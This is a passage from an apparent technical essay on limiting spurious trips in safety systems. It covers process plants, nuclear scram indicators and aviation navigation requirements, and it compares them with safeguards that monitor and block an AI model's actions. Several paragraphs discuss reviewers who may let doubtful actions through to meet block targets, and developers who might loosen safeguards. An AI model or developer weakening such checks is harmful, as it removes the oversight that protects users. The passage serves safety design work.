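A safety function depends on its sensors, logic solver and valves, so engineers calculate each group separately and add the results. The pressure-protection function has 2oo3 transmitters, one logic solver and 1oo2 valves. For this calculation, the transmitters and valves have the failure rates from the example, and the logic solver is ten times as reliable.

| Part | PFD | Trips per year |
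|---|---|---|
| Transmitters (2oo3) | 0.00072 | 0.0022 |
| Logic solver (1oo1) | 0.00088 | 0.0044 |
| Valves (1oo2) | 0.00053 | 0.0876 |
| Whole function | 0.0021 | 0.094 |

The valves cause 93% of the spurious trips, although they have the lowest PFD of the three groups. Better transmitters would barely change the spurious trip rate. An engineer who wants fewer spurious trips should therefore start with the valves, but one who wants fewer missed trips should start with the logic solver, which contributes most to the PFD.

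### Searching for the best designs

Four designs are easy to compare by hand, but a real function offers many more choices. Torres-Echeverria searched for the best trade-offs between PFD, STR and lifecycle cost with a genetic algorithm, which starts with random designs and calculates all three objectives for each. It ranks every design by how many others dominate it, combines features of the better ones, makes some random changes and repeats this for many rounds. The designs that no others dominate at the end form the frontier.

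The first case was a hypothetical gas compressor whose outlet line has to close if the pressure drops, since escaping gas could explode. The choices were the type of each device, one to four devices in each group, the degree of protection against common-cause failures and a test interval of 1 to 24 months. That gave about 680 million combinations. All the groups were parallel, so any one device could trip the plant.

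The plant would have 0.00588 dangerous events a year without protection, and the target was one event in a million years, so the PFD had to be no higher than 0.00017. The chosen design had three transmitters, two logic solvers and three valves. Its PFD was 0.000154, its lifecycle cost was $2.34 million over 15 years, and it tripped spuriously 0.844 times a year. Torres-Echeverria thought this trip rate rather high for a safety system. Based on the thesis's failure rates, the three valves cause about three-quarters of these trips.

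Reducing the PFD further would not have been worthwhile. The design with the lowest PFD listed, 0.000139, improved on this one by only 10%, but it tripped three times as often and cost two and a half times as much.

Some designs that tripped less often and cost less than the chosen one also met the PFD target. One tripped 0.794 times a year and cost about $380,000 less. But the compressor needed SIL 3, and this design qualified only for SIL 2 because IEC 61508 also sets rules on fault tolerance.

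Torres-Echeverria also tried total unavailability as a fourth objective, but it added little because it was calculated from the same dangerous and safe failures as the PFD and the STR.

The second case, a chemical reactor, allowed different technologies within one group of devices. Three of the 64 designs on its frontier show the pattern.

| Design | PFD | Trips per year | Lifecycle cost |
|---|---|---|---|
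| One hydraulic valve | 0.019 | 0.105 | $398,300 |
| One air-operated and one hydraulic valve | 0.00024 | 0.139 | $175,400 |
| Four valves of three kinds, with more transmitters | 0.000027 | 0.521 | $417,700 |

The total cost first falls as the PFD falls, because avoiding accidents saves more than the extra valve costs. Beyond the middle design, which is the cheapest on the frontier, the total cost rises because lowering the PFD further adds more in equipment and lost production than it saves in accidents.

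A design with two hydraulic valves had a PFD of 0.0022, and replacing one with an air-operated valve cut this by a factor of nine. But the model assumed that different technologies never fail from a common cause, which is optimistic because a badly trained technician can make mistakes on both valves.

Many of the last designs on this frontier are poor choices. Between one design and the final one, the PFD fell by about 0.01%, while spurious trips nearly doubled and the cost rose by 60%. As with 2oo2 in the earlier example, a design can be on the frontier because of an advantage too small to matter.

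### What voting adds to the search

In the first two cases, every extra device lowered the PFD and raised the STR. Torres-Echeverria then let the search use voting for a reactor's transmitters and logic solvers, with up to five devices in each group, and ran a second search with only parallel groups for comparison. When Torres-Echeverria ranked the 202 designs from both searches together, only three from the parallel-only search remained on the frontier, and one of those was also in the voting set. For the same PFD, designs with voting generally had fewer spurious trips and lower costs.

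At the end of the frontier with the lowest STR, all the transmitters had to agree before the plant tripped, while at the end with the lowest PFD, any one of them could trip it. A second comparison, in which the search chose test schedules and votes for a fixed set of devices, gave a similar result, with only three of 149 designs coming from the parallel-only search. *Multi-objective optimization of design and testing of safety instrumented systems* (Torres-Echeverría, Martorell and Thompson, 2012) reports the same kind of comparison, and voting again brought a significant improvement.

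In *Multiobjective Optimization of the Performance of Safety Systems*, Eddine, Riad, Youcef and colleagues (2023) studied the firefighting system of a power plant. The plant was already running, so the number of devices was fixed, and they used a genetic algorithm to choose the voting and the test intervals. With 1oo3 voting for the logic solver and the extinguishing system, the PFD was 0.00855. With 2oo3 voting throughout, the PFD was about 3% higher, at 0.00878, but the system had roughly 70% fewer spurious trips.

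These studies used invented plants or reported few details, and Torres-Echeverria estimated some of the costs by judgement, so the exact figures won't apply to another plant. A genetic algorithm can also miss good designs. In the compressor case, three ways of running the search found 19, 36 and 81 designs in the SIL 3 band.

### Cost as a third axis

On the earlier graph, which had only safety and usefulness as axes, replacing one transmitter with a 2oo3 vote pushed the frontier outwards. With cost as a third axis, the single transmitter is still on the frontier because it is cheaper than the 2oo3 vote.

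The same is true of AI safeguards. Suppose two sets of safeguards miss the same share of dangerous actions. One preserves 98% of the model's usefulness and needs ten human reviewers, while the other preserves 96% and needs two. The first is better on the two-way graph, but a developer may reasonably prefer the second. If usefulness means the share of work that gets done, the graph leaves out the reviewers' pay. Two axes are enough if usefulness means expected utility, because the developer can subtract the pay from it.

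The cost of buying and running the safeguards would be a better third axis than the lifecycle cost in Torres-Echeverria's model, because it contains only what the other two axes leave out. Lifecycle cost includes the production lost to spurious trips and the expected cost of accidents, so it counts both failures a second time. It also requires a price for deaths, which Torres-Echeverria acknowledges is controversial.

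Someone writing a minimum usefulness requirement can probably leave that cost to the developer. IEC 61511 requires a SIL and a maximum spurious trip rate for each function but no maximum budget, and the plant's owner already has an incentive to find the cheapest design that meets both. A developer has the same incentive, and can decide not to deploy the model if even the cheapest acceptable safeguards cost more than it is worth.

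The larger difference is that an engineer with a table of failure rates can calculate where thousands of designs fall on the graph without building any of them. No such table exists for an untrusted model and its checkers, so a developer has to test each setting, and the frontier will consist of a few measured points with gaps between them.

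## Setting a spurious-trip limit for a process plant

The pressure-protection function in the last section has a calculated spurious trip rate (STR) of 0.094 a year, or one trip in about 11 years. The safety standards require a plant's owner to set a limit on the acceptable rate but don't specify the number. Owners usually base it on money.

### What the standards require

IEC 61511 requires a safety requirements specification, a document that states what each safety function must do and how reliably. Clause 10.3.2 lists 29 items that belong in it. Ye quotes one of them as the "maximum allowable spurious trip rate" for each safety instrumented function.

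The standard doesn't set a maximum spurious-trip rate or give a method for choosing one. The first edition, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009), lists the maximum rate alongside requirements for resetting the system and responding to faults. The official guidance to that edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2008), adds only that the specification should include any target frequency for spurious trips. Lundteigen and Rausand note that IEC 61511 requires designers to estimate the rate and consider it when choosing a design, but doesn't explain how.

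Owners can also choose to set no limit. Ed Marszal is president of Kenexis, a process-safety consultancy, and has worked on the American committee for the standard since 1994. He says that the maximum allowable rate is sometimes infinity, for example in a batch plant that can restart five minutes after a trip. Having no limit saves calculation where trips are harmless and cost little. But even cheap trips can lead operators to bypass the function, so the owner should at least check that they will be rare.

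IEC 61508 is no more help, because it treats spurious trips as the result of "safe failures". ISO/TR 12489, a technical report for the oil, gas and petrochemical industries, gives them more weight. Signoret and Collas (2016), in *ISO/TR 12489 Executive summary*, reject the common idea that risk disappears once a plant reaches a safe state, because pressure can rise after a shutdown and accidents often occur during restarts. The report shows engineers how to estimate both kinds of failure and so find a good compromise. However, it is only a guideline, as Brissaud (2022) makes clear in *Review of the calculation methods of ISO/TR 12489*, so it doesn't oblige a company to reach any particular compromise.

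Another technical report, ISA's *Safety Integrity Level (SIL) Verification of Safety Instrumented Functions* (2022), helps engineers check whether a design meets the "spurious trip rate constraints" on a function, but somebody must already have set those constraints. An engineer who follows IEC 61511 and this report will therefore have to state a limit and will know how to check a design against it, but will still need another way to choose the limit.

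### Safety targets and trip limits

IEC doesn't prescribe a safety integrity level (SIL) for a particular plant either. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016) provides a framework for setting one and leaves the choice to people who know the application. But for the SIL, IEC 61511 has a whole part on how to make this choice. According to ISA, Part 3 explains tolerable risk and several ways to work out how much risk reduction is needed to protect staff, the public and the environment.

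In the simplest calculation, as for the gas compressor in the last section, engineers work out the highest acceptable probability of failure on demand (PFD) from the tolerable frequency of an accident and the frequency of demands. Tolerable frequencies usually depend on harm to people. EEMUA's *Application of IEC 61511 to safety instrumented systems in the process industries* (2025), a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, has an annex on tolerable risk that covers the individual frequency of fatality and the risk to society. The guide also includes cost-benefit analysis as part of the British principle of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable. A company may also use IEC 61511 to protect its property, and its own losses then help to set the SIL.

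A spurious trip mostly costs the owner money. Two plants with the same hazards and the same neighbours should need similar SILs, but the one with the more valuable product has reason to set a stricter trip limit. Regulators set such limits in some other industries, but process-plant owners can usually decide how much lost production to accept.

### When the trip is a hazard

There are exceptions, such as Kenexis's example of a hydrocracker, a refinery unit in which oil reacts with hydrogen at high pressure. If the reaction starts to run away, a safety function opens a valve and vents the reactor to a flare, which burns the gas. Opening the valve unnecessarily sends a large amount of flammable material to the flare and may damage the reactor's lining, which could later cause a leak.

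In such a case, the limit should come from tolerable risk, as the SIL does. Suppose one in 100 spurious openings would seriously injure somebody, and the company tolerates one such injury in 10,000 years. The valve may then open spuriously no more than once in 100 years, however little the lost production costs.

The design may have to change too. A spring pushes most shutdown valves to the safe position when the power or air supply fails, so a failed supply causes a trip. In many hydrocrackers, the spring instead holds the venting valve closed, and air pressure opens it. A loss of air then doesn't vent the reactor by mistake, but it also prevents the valve from opening when it should, so there are fewer spurious trips but more missed ones. The first edition of IEC 61511, in the Bureau of Indian Standards version, requires such devices to have a backup supply and monitoring that detects a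 loss of power or a broken circuit, which are meant to recover the lost safety.

### The economic method

When a spurious trip only costs money, the owner can compare the cost of preventing trips with the cost of having them. Cenosco's *SIS Spurious Trip Calculator*, part of its IMS software, makes this comparison for one group of sensors or valves at a time.

1. The user enters the cost of one trip, either as a fixed sum or as the hours of downtime multiplied by the loss per hour.
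2. The calculator multiplies this cost by the trip rate to get the expected loss per year, once for the existing design and once for a design with extra devices. The difference is the yearly benefit.
3. It works out what the extra devices cost each year, which is their price spread over ten years plus the additional tests and repairs.
4. It calculates the return on average capital employed, and describes the investment as justified if the return is above 15%.

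In Cenosco's example, a pressure sensor causes 0.01 spurious trips a year, and each trip stops the plant for four hours at $100,000 an hour. The expected loss is $4,000 a year. If 4% of failures have a common cause, adding a second sensor and requiring both to agree before a trip (2oo2) cuts the rate to 0.0004 a year and the expected loss to $160. The benefit is $3,840 a year. Cenosco gives $2,400 because it mistakenly makes the 2oo2 trip rate ten times too high.

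Here is a complete case with invented costs. A single transmitter has the failure rates from the last section, so it causes 0.044 spurious trips a year. Two more transmitters and a 2oo3 vote would reduce this to 0.0022. The two cost $8,000 to buy and install, or $800 a year over ten years, and they add $400 a year in tests and repairs. Each trip stops production for eight hours, which costs plant A $5,000 an hour and plant B $10,000. The return is

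$$\text{return} = \frac{B - D - M}{I}$$

where $B$ is the yearly benefit, $D$ the yearly share of the price, $M$ the extra tests and repairs, and $I$ the full price.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one trip | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Yearly loss with one transmitter | $1,760 | $3,520 |
| Yearly loss with 2oo3 | $88 | $176 |
| Yearly benefit | $1,672 | $3,344 |
| Yearly cost of the extra transmitters | $1,200 | $1,200 |
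| Net gain per year | $472 | $2,144 |
| Return on $8,000 | 5.9% | 26.8% |

Plant B should buy the transmitters, and plant A should not. An accountant might calculate the returns using the transmitters' average value over the ten years, $4,000, instead of their full price. That would double both returns, but plant A's would still be below 15%. With the full price, the return reaches 15% when a trip costs about $57,000.

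The trip limit is a result of this calculation. Plant B's owner can specify 0.0022 trips a year for the transmitters, while plant A's owner has to accept 0.044. A trip costs only twice as much at plant B, but the limit is 20 times as strict because owners can only add whole transmitters. The limit also depends on the return the owner requires. If plant B's owner wanted 30%, the plant would keep its single transmitter.

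Cenosco says safety rarely enters the calculation because a spurious trip puts the process into a safe state. Signoret and Collas reject this view, and an owner who agrees with them should add an allowance for the risk of restarting to the cost of each trip. The calculator also doesn't check for missed trips. A 2oo2 vote has a higher PFD than a single sensor, so Cenosco tells designers to confirm afterwards that the function still meets its target, and notes that they often choose 2oo3 for this reason.

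The method is less helpful for valves. According to Cenosco, replacing a single valve with an arrangement that tolerates both kinds of fault takes three additional valves, which are expensive and complicated to install. The valves caused 93% of the spurious trips in the pressure-protection function, so replacing them this way would be the most effective improvement, but it may also be the hardest to justify.

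Kenexis recommends a simpler rule. For each instrument, the designer asks whether its failure would shut the plant down at a cost of more than, say, $500,000. If so, the design must tolerate one such failure. Kenexis argues that this produces designs at least as good as the calculations do, with less work. But the rule ignores the failure rate and the price of the extra device. With a $500,000 threshold, plant B would keep its single transmitter and miss a 27% return. A plant could reduce this problem by setting a lower threshold for transmitters than for valves.

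### Spurious trip levels

Risknowlogy, a functional-safety company, promotes a scheme for spurious trips that works much like the SIL does for missed ones. Its *Spurious trip level (STL) versus SIL* defines numbered levels with no upper limit, each with a tenth of the previous level's probability of failing safe. A company chooses the level a function needs based on the cost of a trip. The table combines Risknowlogy's example of a cost scale with the probability for each level.

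| Level | Cost of one trip | Probability of failing safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | Up to €100,000 | No requirement |
| 1 | €100,000 to €500,000 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 2 | €500,000 to €1 million | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 3 | €1 million to €5 million | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| 4 | €5 million to €10 million | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |
| 5 | €10 million to €20 million | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |
| 6 | €20 million to €50 million | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |

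The standards don't define these levels, and Risknowlogy says that each company must decide how much financial loss it can take. The scheme lets owners and suppliers state a requirement briefly, and it makes them consider the cost of a trip before they choose a design.

The example scale is hard to justify on cost alone. Multiplying the highest cost in each band by the highest probability gives €50,000 at level 1 but €50 at level 6, so the scale is about a thousand times as strict for the most expensive trips. A company that could go bankrupt after one €50 million trip might want this, but a large company that followed the scale would probably spend too much on preventing trips. The scale also uses probabilities, which are harder to check than a yearly count of trips.

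### Limits for each function and for the whole plant

Many companies avoid all this by giving every function the same limit, such as one spurious trip in ten years. Kenexis objects that such a limit says nothing about how often the whole plant will stop. If a plant has 50 functions that each trip 0.1 times a year, and every trip stops the plant, it will stop about five times a year:

$$50 \times 0.1 = 5$$

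Every function would meet its limit, but the plant would still stop about once every ten weeks. The pressure-protection function, at 0.094 trips a year, would also meet its limit.

An owner can instead start with a limit for the whole plant. Kenexis mentions the goal of having fewer spurious trips than major turnarounds, which are long planned maintenance shutdowns that might come every five years. If a limit of one trip in five years is divided equally among 50 functions, each function is allowed 0.004 trips a year, or one in 250 years. The transmitters and logic solver of the pressure-protection function would cause more trips than this even if the valves were perfect. Kenexis warns that a dangerous plant that needs many safety instruments may not be able to meet the goal.

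Adding up the trip rates of the functions can also overstate how often the plant will stop, because functions often share equipment. Suppose that 50 functions like the pressure-protection function share one logic solver, and that each pair of valves serves five of them. The ten pairs of valves would cause about 0.88 trips a year, the 50 groups of transmitters 0.11, and the logic solver less than 0.01. The plant would stop about once a year, but adding up the rates of the 50 functions would give 4.7 stops a year. An engineer should therefore add up the trip rates of the devices, counting each device once.

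Equal limits also don't account for the consequences of each failure. In Kenexis's example, a shutoff valve on a fired heater may stop the whole plant if it fails, while a bleed valve that opens by mistake doesn't affect the process, although it may be a safety problem. The owner's expected yearly loss is $\sum_i s_i c_i$, where $s_i$ is the yearly rate of spurious trips from device $i$ and $c_i$ is the cost of each one. A strict limit on the bleed valve would hardly change this sum.

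A limit for each function can even hide a hazard. Several functions may open the venting valve on a hydrocracker, and each could meet its own limit while the valve opened far too often. In the Kenexis podcast, Marszal recommends setting the limit for the valve in such cases, and calls the standard's focus on individual functions "kind of dumb". Marszal considers a blanket requirement of one trip in five or ten years reasonable, because starting up and shutting down are generally the most dangerous times in a plant. But Marszal also wants owners to look separately at any trip that creates a new hazard.

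The same problem arises when several safeguards check one AI model. If ten independent checks each block 1% of harmless tasks, together they block nearly 10%.

### Partial trips

Owners can also reduce the cost of each trip by shutting down only part of the process. Kenexis gives the example of a Claus reactor, which turns hydrogen sulphide from a refinery's waste gas into sulphur. This unit often limits how much oil the refinery can process, so operators add pure oxygen to its air supply to speed up the reaction. Too much oxygen can set the catalyst on fire, so a safety function closes the inlets if the temperature gets too high. The refinery then can't treat its waste gas and may have to shut down completely.

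Now suppose the system detects a fault in the temperature sensor. Tripping the reactor could stop the refinery for no reason, but running it without the sensor risks a fire that nobody notices in time. Marszal suggests turning off only the pure oxygen and running the reactor on air until somebody repairs the sensor. The refinery processes a little less oil in the meantime, and the risk of a fire falls.

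In an invented example, a full trip stops a refinery for 48 hours at $50,000 an hour, which costs $2.4 million. An event that cuts production by 10% during a 72-hour repair costs $360,000, so the owner could accept more than six times as many of these events as full trips for the same yearly loss.

IEC 61511 permits this kind of response. A note in the first edition (Bureau of Indian Standards version) says that a plant may respond to a fault by shutting down only the part of the process that relies on the faulty equipment for protection. But if the plant keeps running without a working safety function, other measures must reduce the risk by at least as much as that function did, and the repair must not take longer than the designers assumed. For the Claus reactor, the owner would have to show that running on air, with any other precautions, is safe enough.

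This kind of partial trip also works only when the system detects that the sensor has failed. If the sensor reads falsely high with no sign of a fault, the system can't distinguish the reading from one caused by a real fire and has to close the inlets.

### Availability targets

Under IEC 61511, the owner has to specify how many spurious trips to allow, but not an availability target, meaning the share of the year the plant should run. Engineers calculate the unavailability of the safety function and the loss of production separately. For example, the Norwegian method in *PDS Method Handbook* (Hauge and Onshus, 2009) covers both. An availability target fits more naturally in ISO 20815, a separate standard for production assurance that Signoret and Collas list.

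An owner can derive a trip limit from such a target. Suppose the owner will accept losing 0.5% of the year, about 44 hours, to spurious trips, and each trip stops the plant for 48 hours. This allows about 0.9 trips a year. If the owner splits this equally among 50 functions that share no equipment, each may trip about once in 55 years. With the common limit of once in ten years, the plant would lose 240 hours a year, or 2.7%, even though each function alone would account for only about 0.05%. Stops for other reasons would add to this.

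The specification also has to state whether a target applies to the plant or to the safety function. A 99.9% availability target allows a plant about nine hours of downtime a year, but a safety function could meet the same target even if its spurious trips stopped the plant every month.

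## Limits set by regulators in nuclear power and satellite navigation

The owner of a process plant usually chooses the plant's spurious-trip limits, but in nuclear power and civil aviation, official bodies publish figures that apply to everyone. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts unplanned reactor shutdowns and steps up its inspections of plants that have too many. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets requirements that a satellite navigation signal must meet before aircraft rely on it.

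### Counting reactor shutdowns

A scram is a rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor, for example by inserting control rods to stop the chain reaction. Every quarter, US plant owners report each reactor's unplanned scrams and its critical hours, meaning the time it spent sustaining a chain reaction. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) gives the formula, which covers the previous four quarters:

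$$\text{value} = \frac{\text{unplanned scrams}}{\text{critical hours}} \times 7{,}000$$

A reactor that runs for 80% of the year is critical for about 7,000 hours, so the value is roughly the number of scrams in a typical year. Six scrams in 8,183 critical hours give a value of 5.1. The NRC shows no value for a reactor with fewer than 2,400 critical hours, because a single scram could push it over the first threshold.

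The count includes both automatic and manual scrams. The industry's trade association (NEI, 2013) lists equipment failures, human error and "spurious signals" among the causes that count. The count excludes planned tests and precautionary shutdowns when a tornado or fire threatens the power lines. A correct scram after a turbine failure therefore counts the same as one caused by a faulty sensor.

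The table combines the thresholds with the responses in NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026).

| Value | Band | Basis for the threshold | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3.0 | Green | | Normal inspections |
| Above 3.0 | White | About 95% of plants had stayed below it | The owner finds the cause, and the NRC inspects that work |
| Above 6.0 | Yellow | Core damage more likely by 1 in 100,000 per year | A broader inspection and a public meeting |
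| Above 25.0 | Red | Core damage more likely by 1 in 10,000 per year | An outside review of safety culture, a still larger inspection and possibly an order to shut down |

The first threshold identifies plants that are unusual for the industry. For the other two, analysts used risk models of a sample of plants to find how many scrams would raise the frequency of core damage by the chosen amount. According to the NRC, even a plant in the red band would have some margin before it posed an undue risk to the public.

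The Callaway plant in Missouri crossed the first threshold after three unplanned scrams in 2020, GlobalSpec reported. Three scrams in a full year of operation would have given a score of only 2.4, but Callaway had run for fewer hours than usual. Such cases are uncommon. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* reports that 90 of the 95 US reactors were in the top performance category for 2025 and the other five were in the second. These categories take into account problems of every kind, not only scrams.

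### Why a safety regulator tracks shutdowns

*Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) gives two reasons for using scrams as a performance measure. Events that upset a plant can challenge its safety systems and operators, and scram data leave little room for interpretation. A scram stops the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat that the plant has to remove. If the cooling equipment then fails, a false trip can lead to an accident just as a real one can.

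It therefore makes sense for the NRC to count both kinds of trip together. The owner then has a reason to prevent turbine failures as well as sensor faults, and nobody has to argue about which trips were false.

But the indicator is slow to detect a decline. The first threshold has stayed at 3.0 since the programme began in 2000, while King reports roughly half as many scrams a year since 2020 as in the first five years. The industry had 92 scrams in 2000. If it now has about half as many, each reactor averages one scram every two years. A reactor running 8,000 hours a year needs four scrams in that year to cross the threshold. If one reactor's underlying rate tripled to 1.5 a year and its scrams followed a Poisson process, it would have only about a 7% chance of crossing the threshold in any given year.

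In addition to using the threshold, the NRC has inspectors follow up every unplanned scram, as Riti (2026) points out on behalf of the industry in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*.

### Could the count discourage a needed shutdown?

Soon after the programme began, some industry representatives objected to counting manual scrams. They feared that an operator facing, say, a failing pump might hesitate to shut the reactor down because the scram would count against the plant. NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) announced a six-month trial of an alternative measure, which counted any unplanned action that took a reactor from critical to shut down within 15 minutes.

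Both indicators recorded the same eight scrams at the plants in the trial. But when NRC staff looked back at the 92 scrams of 2000, they found 13 that the alternative would probably have missed. The alternative also didn't remove operators' reason to hesitate before a manual scram, since most manual scrams would still have counted under the new name. The NRC therefore kept the original indicator (NRC, 2002).

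The NRC cited no case of an operator holding back from a scram, and eight scrams were far too few to show whether anyone had. The worry is still plausible, but the effect is probably limited because a high count leads first to an inspection rather than a fine or a shutdown.

The details are still under discussion. NEI (2024) proposed clarifying when a manual scram is just the last step of a normal shutdown, but left this out of its latest reporting guideline. King says that NRC staff dropped plans to revise all the indicators at once and intended to review them one by one from January 2026.

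### Integrity, continuity and availability

A satellite navigation system can give an aircraft a wrong position without warning, or no position at all. ICAO sets separate requirements for these two failures. The figures below are for a Category I precision approach, in which the signal guides an aircraft down towards the runway until the pilots can see the runway or have to abandon the approach.

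| Property | Meaning | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Chance of misleading information without a warning within 6 seconds | At most 2 in 10 million per approach |
| Continuity | Chance of losing the service during the operation | At most 8 in a million per 15 seconds |
| Availability | Share of time in which the service is usable | At least 99% to 99.999%, depending on the location |

These figures appear in ICAO's *Proposals for the Amendment of Annex 10, Volume I, Concerning GNSS* (2013). *Adoption of Amendment 95 to Annex 10, Vol I* (2026), a summary from Fiji's aviation authority, CAAF, lists changes to some definitions but none to the figures. This amendment is the latest to the standard and applies from November 26, 2026.

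If an approach takes 150 seconds, the allowed chance of losing guidance is about 8 in 100,000, which is 400 times the allowed chance of misleading guidance. The limit on misleading guidance is stricter because pilots who trust a false position may hit the ground, while those who lose guidance can climb away and try again. The availability requirement is looser still. At 99%, the service could be unavailable for 88 hours a year, but a crew that knows about an outage before starting an approach can choose a different approach or airport.

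### How false alerts use up the continuity allowance

Satellites alone don't provide enough integrity. In ICAO's proposal, the chance that a GPS satellite develops a large error without an alert within 10 seconds may be as high as 1 in 100,000 per hour. Even for cruising flight, the navigation system as a whole may mislead the crew at most once in 10 million hours. Additional monitoring has to make up the difference, but monitors sometimes raise false alerts. A false alert during an approach deprives the crew of the service just as an equipment failure would.

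The continuity requirement therefore has to cover false alerts along with everything else that interrupts the service:

$$P_{\text{failure}} + P_{\text{true alert}} + P_{\text{false alert}} \le 8 \times 10^{-6} \text{ per 15 seconds}$$

ICAO's table gives only the total, so the shares in this example are invented. If a designer expects equipment failures and true alerts to use up half the allowance, false alerts may interrupt no more than 4 in a million 15-second periods.

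The monitor compares two estimates of the aircraft's height once per period. When nothing is wrong, the difference between them varies randomly around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. If this variation is normally distributed, the alert threshold must be at least $4.61\sigma$ to keep false alerts within their share.

The designer then has to check integrity. Suppose a fault shifts one of the estimates in 1 of every 100,000 approaches. To keep undetected faults below 2 in 10 million approaches, the monitor must catch 98% of the dangerous ones. It can do this only if the shift exceeds the alert threshold by at least $2.05\sigma$, for a total shift of at least $6.66\sigma$. If height errors of up to 8 metres are harmless, the approach is safe as long as $\sigma$ is no more than 1.20 metres. Because $\sigma$ changes as the satellites move across the sky, the system has to declare the approach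 unavailable whenever $\sigma$ rises above this limit.

Now suppose the airlines complain and the designer cuts the false-alert allowance to a tenth. The threshold rises to $5.07\sigma$, and the smallest shift the monitor reliably catches rises to $7.12\sigma$. The approach is then usable only while $\sigma$ is at most 1.12 metres. The airlines get fewer interruptions during approaches, but the service is available for fewer hours. Integrity is unchanged.

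### Can poor service justify weaker integrity?

ICAO's table contains no such permission. For cruising flight, the continuity requirement ranges from 1 failure in 10,000 hours to 1 in 100 million, depending on traffic, airspace complexity and the other navigation aids available. The integrity requirement is the same in all these conditions. For Category I approaches, a note in the 2012 proposal allows operations in areas where the signal misses the continuity requirement, provided that suitable precautions have been considered. The note makes no such exception for integrity.

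A better backup is one such precaution. ICAO's guidance on the microwave landing system, a ground-based alternative, considers approaches among obstacles, where losing guidance is especially dangerous. In an example that CAAF reproduces, the aircraft is exposed to the obstacles for 90 seconds instead of 60, so either the main guidance must average 6,000 hours between outages or the backup must average 2,250 hours. A developer who sends flagged AI tasks to a stronger fallback model makes a similar trade, since each interruption then does less harm.

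Crews can also switch to a less demanding operation. The least precise approach with vertical guidance in ICAO's table allows a vertical error of 20 metres, compared with 4 to 6 metres for Category I, and a warning may take 10 seconds instead of 6. The permitted chance of misleading information is still 2 in 10 million, but for an approach that tolerates larger errors. Pilots must see the runway from higher up, so they can't land in some weather that a Category I approach would allow.

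The nuclear rules also keep the two matters separate. The NRC's listed responses to a high scram count include inspections, meetings and orders, but not relaxing the conditions under which a reactor must shut down.

### An indicator or an entry requirement for AI

The scram count is an indicator, so a plant can cross the first threshold and keep running while the owner and the NRC look for the cause. ICAO's figures, by contrast, are an entry requirement. In the Philippine version of the standard, CAAP (2023), the signal "shall meet" them when used with a fault-free receiver. This assumption separates failures of the service from failures of the user's own equipment.

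Testing an AI system against an entry requirement would show whether its safeguard blocks too much before anyone relied on the system. But the test tasks may differ from real work, and the requirement would keep a safe but less useful model off the market. Such a restriction is easier to justify for aircraft, because losing guidance near the ground is dangerous in itself. A false block in a coding task usually isn't dangerous, although it could be if it interrupts a half-finished change to a live system.

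An indicator would measure real work and detect changes after deployment. Data accumulate much faster for a widely used AI agent than for a reactor, so an indicator suits the agent better in that respect. It also allows for an innocent explanation, such as users starting to give the agent riskier tasks, but it acts only after the losses have begun. A developer could use both forms, with an entry test at launch and an indicator afterwards.

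The worry about manual scrams would apply to AI reviewers too. If every action they stop counts against a target, they have a reason to let a doubtful one through. The NRC counts correct and false scrams together, and a reactor owner can lower that total by maintaining the turbine so that fewer real demands occur. If AI blocks were counted the same way, a developer could lower the total by loosening the safeguard, unless a separate safety requirement prevented it.

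The regulators' numbers are no use for AI. The threshold of 3.0 came from the past performance of similar reactors, and those of 6.0 and 25.0 came from models of core damage. Nobody has a comparable model that links false blocks to catastrophes. ICAO's limit of 8 in a million reflects what happens when an aircraft loses guidance for a few seconds close to the ground, whereas a false block in Claude Code's auto mode usually leads to one retry.

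The method behind the NRC's first threshold might work better. A regulator could collect false-block rates from many similar AI deployments and investigate the worst 5%. The NRC has kept the same figure for more than 25 years, but an AI regulator would have to update its threshold often because developers now replace their models every few months.

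## Estimating how often people will bypass the safeguard

Even someone who cares only about safety has a reason to limit spurious trips, because they can lead to accidents and bypasses. That reason is stronger if people bypass safeguards often and would do so less with fewer false alarms.

### Restarts after a false trip

A trip stresses the equipment, and operators then have to restart the plant from an unusual state, using procedures they seldom need. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board cites an industry estimate that accidents happen five times as often during startup as during normal operation. It also cites a 2010 study in which half of all refinery incidents occurred during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. The factor of five dates from a 1992 review of large property losses, but the US Environmental Protection Agency repeated the general warning in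 *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021).

These figures cover every kind of startup. In one of the CSB's cases, two people died when a pesticide unit was restarted after a long outage. The unit had a new control system that its operators hadn't been properly trained to use. A restart after a false trip should be less dangerous, because nobody has changed the equipment. But it is unplanned, and the people doing it may be in a hurry.

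Even a small risk of an accident at each restart can matter. In the earlier comparison of designs, 1oo2 voting had a slightly lower probability of failure on demand (PFD) than 2oo3, but about 0.085 more spurious trips a year. If there is one demand every ten years, the lower PFD prevents about 0.000018 accidents a year. The restarts after the extra trips cancel that benefit if about one in 4,600 causes an equally serious accident.

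Restarting may require a bypass. In *Functional Safety: Finding the right balance* (2017), process-safety consultants Vaudrey and de Salis describe a safety function that stops a pump when the pressure is low. Because the pressure is always low before the pump starts, the operator has to override the trip, and somebody has to remember to remove the override afterwards.

### The explosion at Grangemouth

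Some bypasses last for years. In March 1987, an explosion at BP's refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, killed a contractor. IChemE's *The fires and explosion at BP Oil Grangemouth Refinery Ltd* reproduces HSE's report on its investigation of the accident.

The explosion happened in a hydrocracker. Oil and hydrogen from the reactors flowed into a separator at 155 bar. The liquid at the bottom passed through control valves into a second separator, which normally ran at 9 bar. If the liquid ran out, high-pressure gas would flow into the second separator. A trip was supposed to close the valves before that happened.

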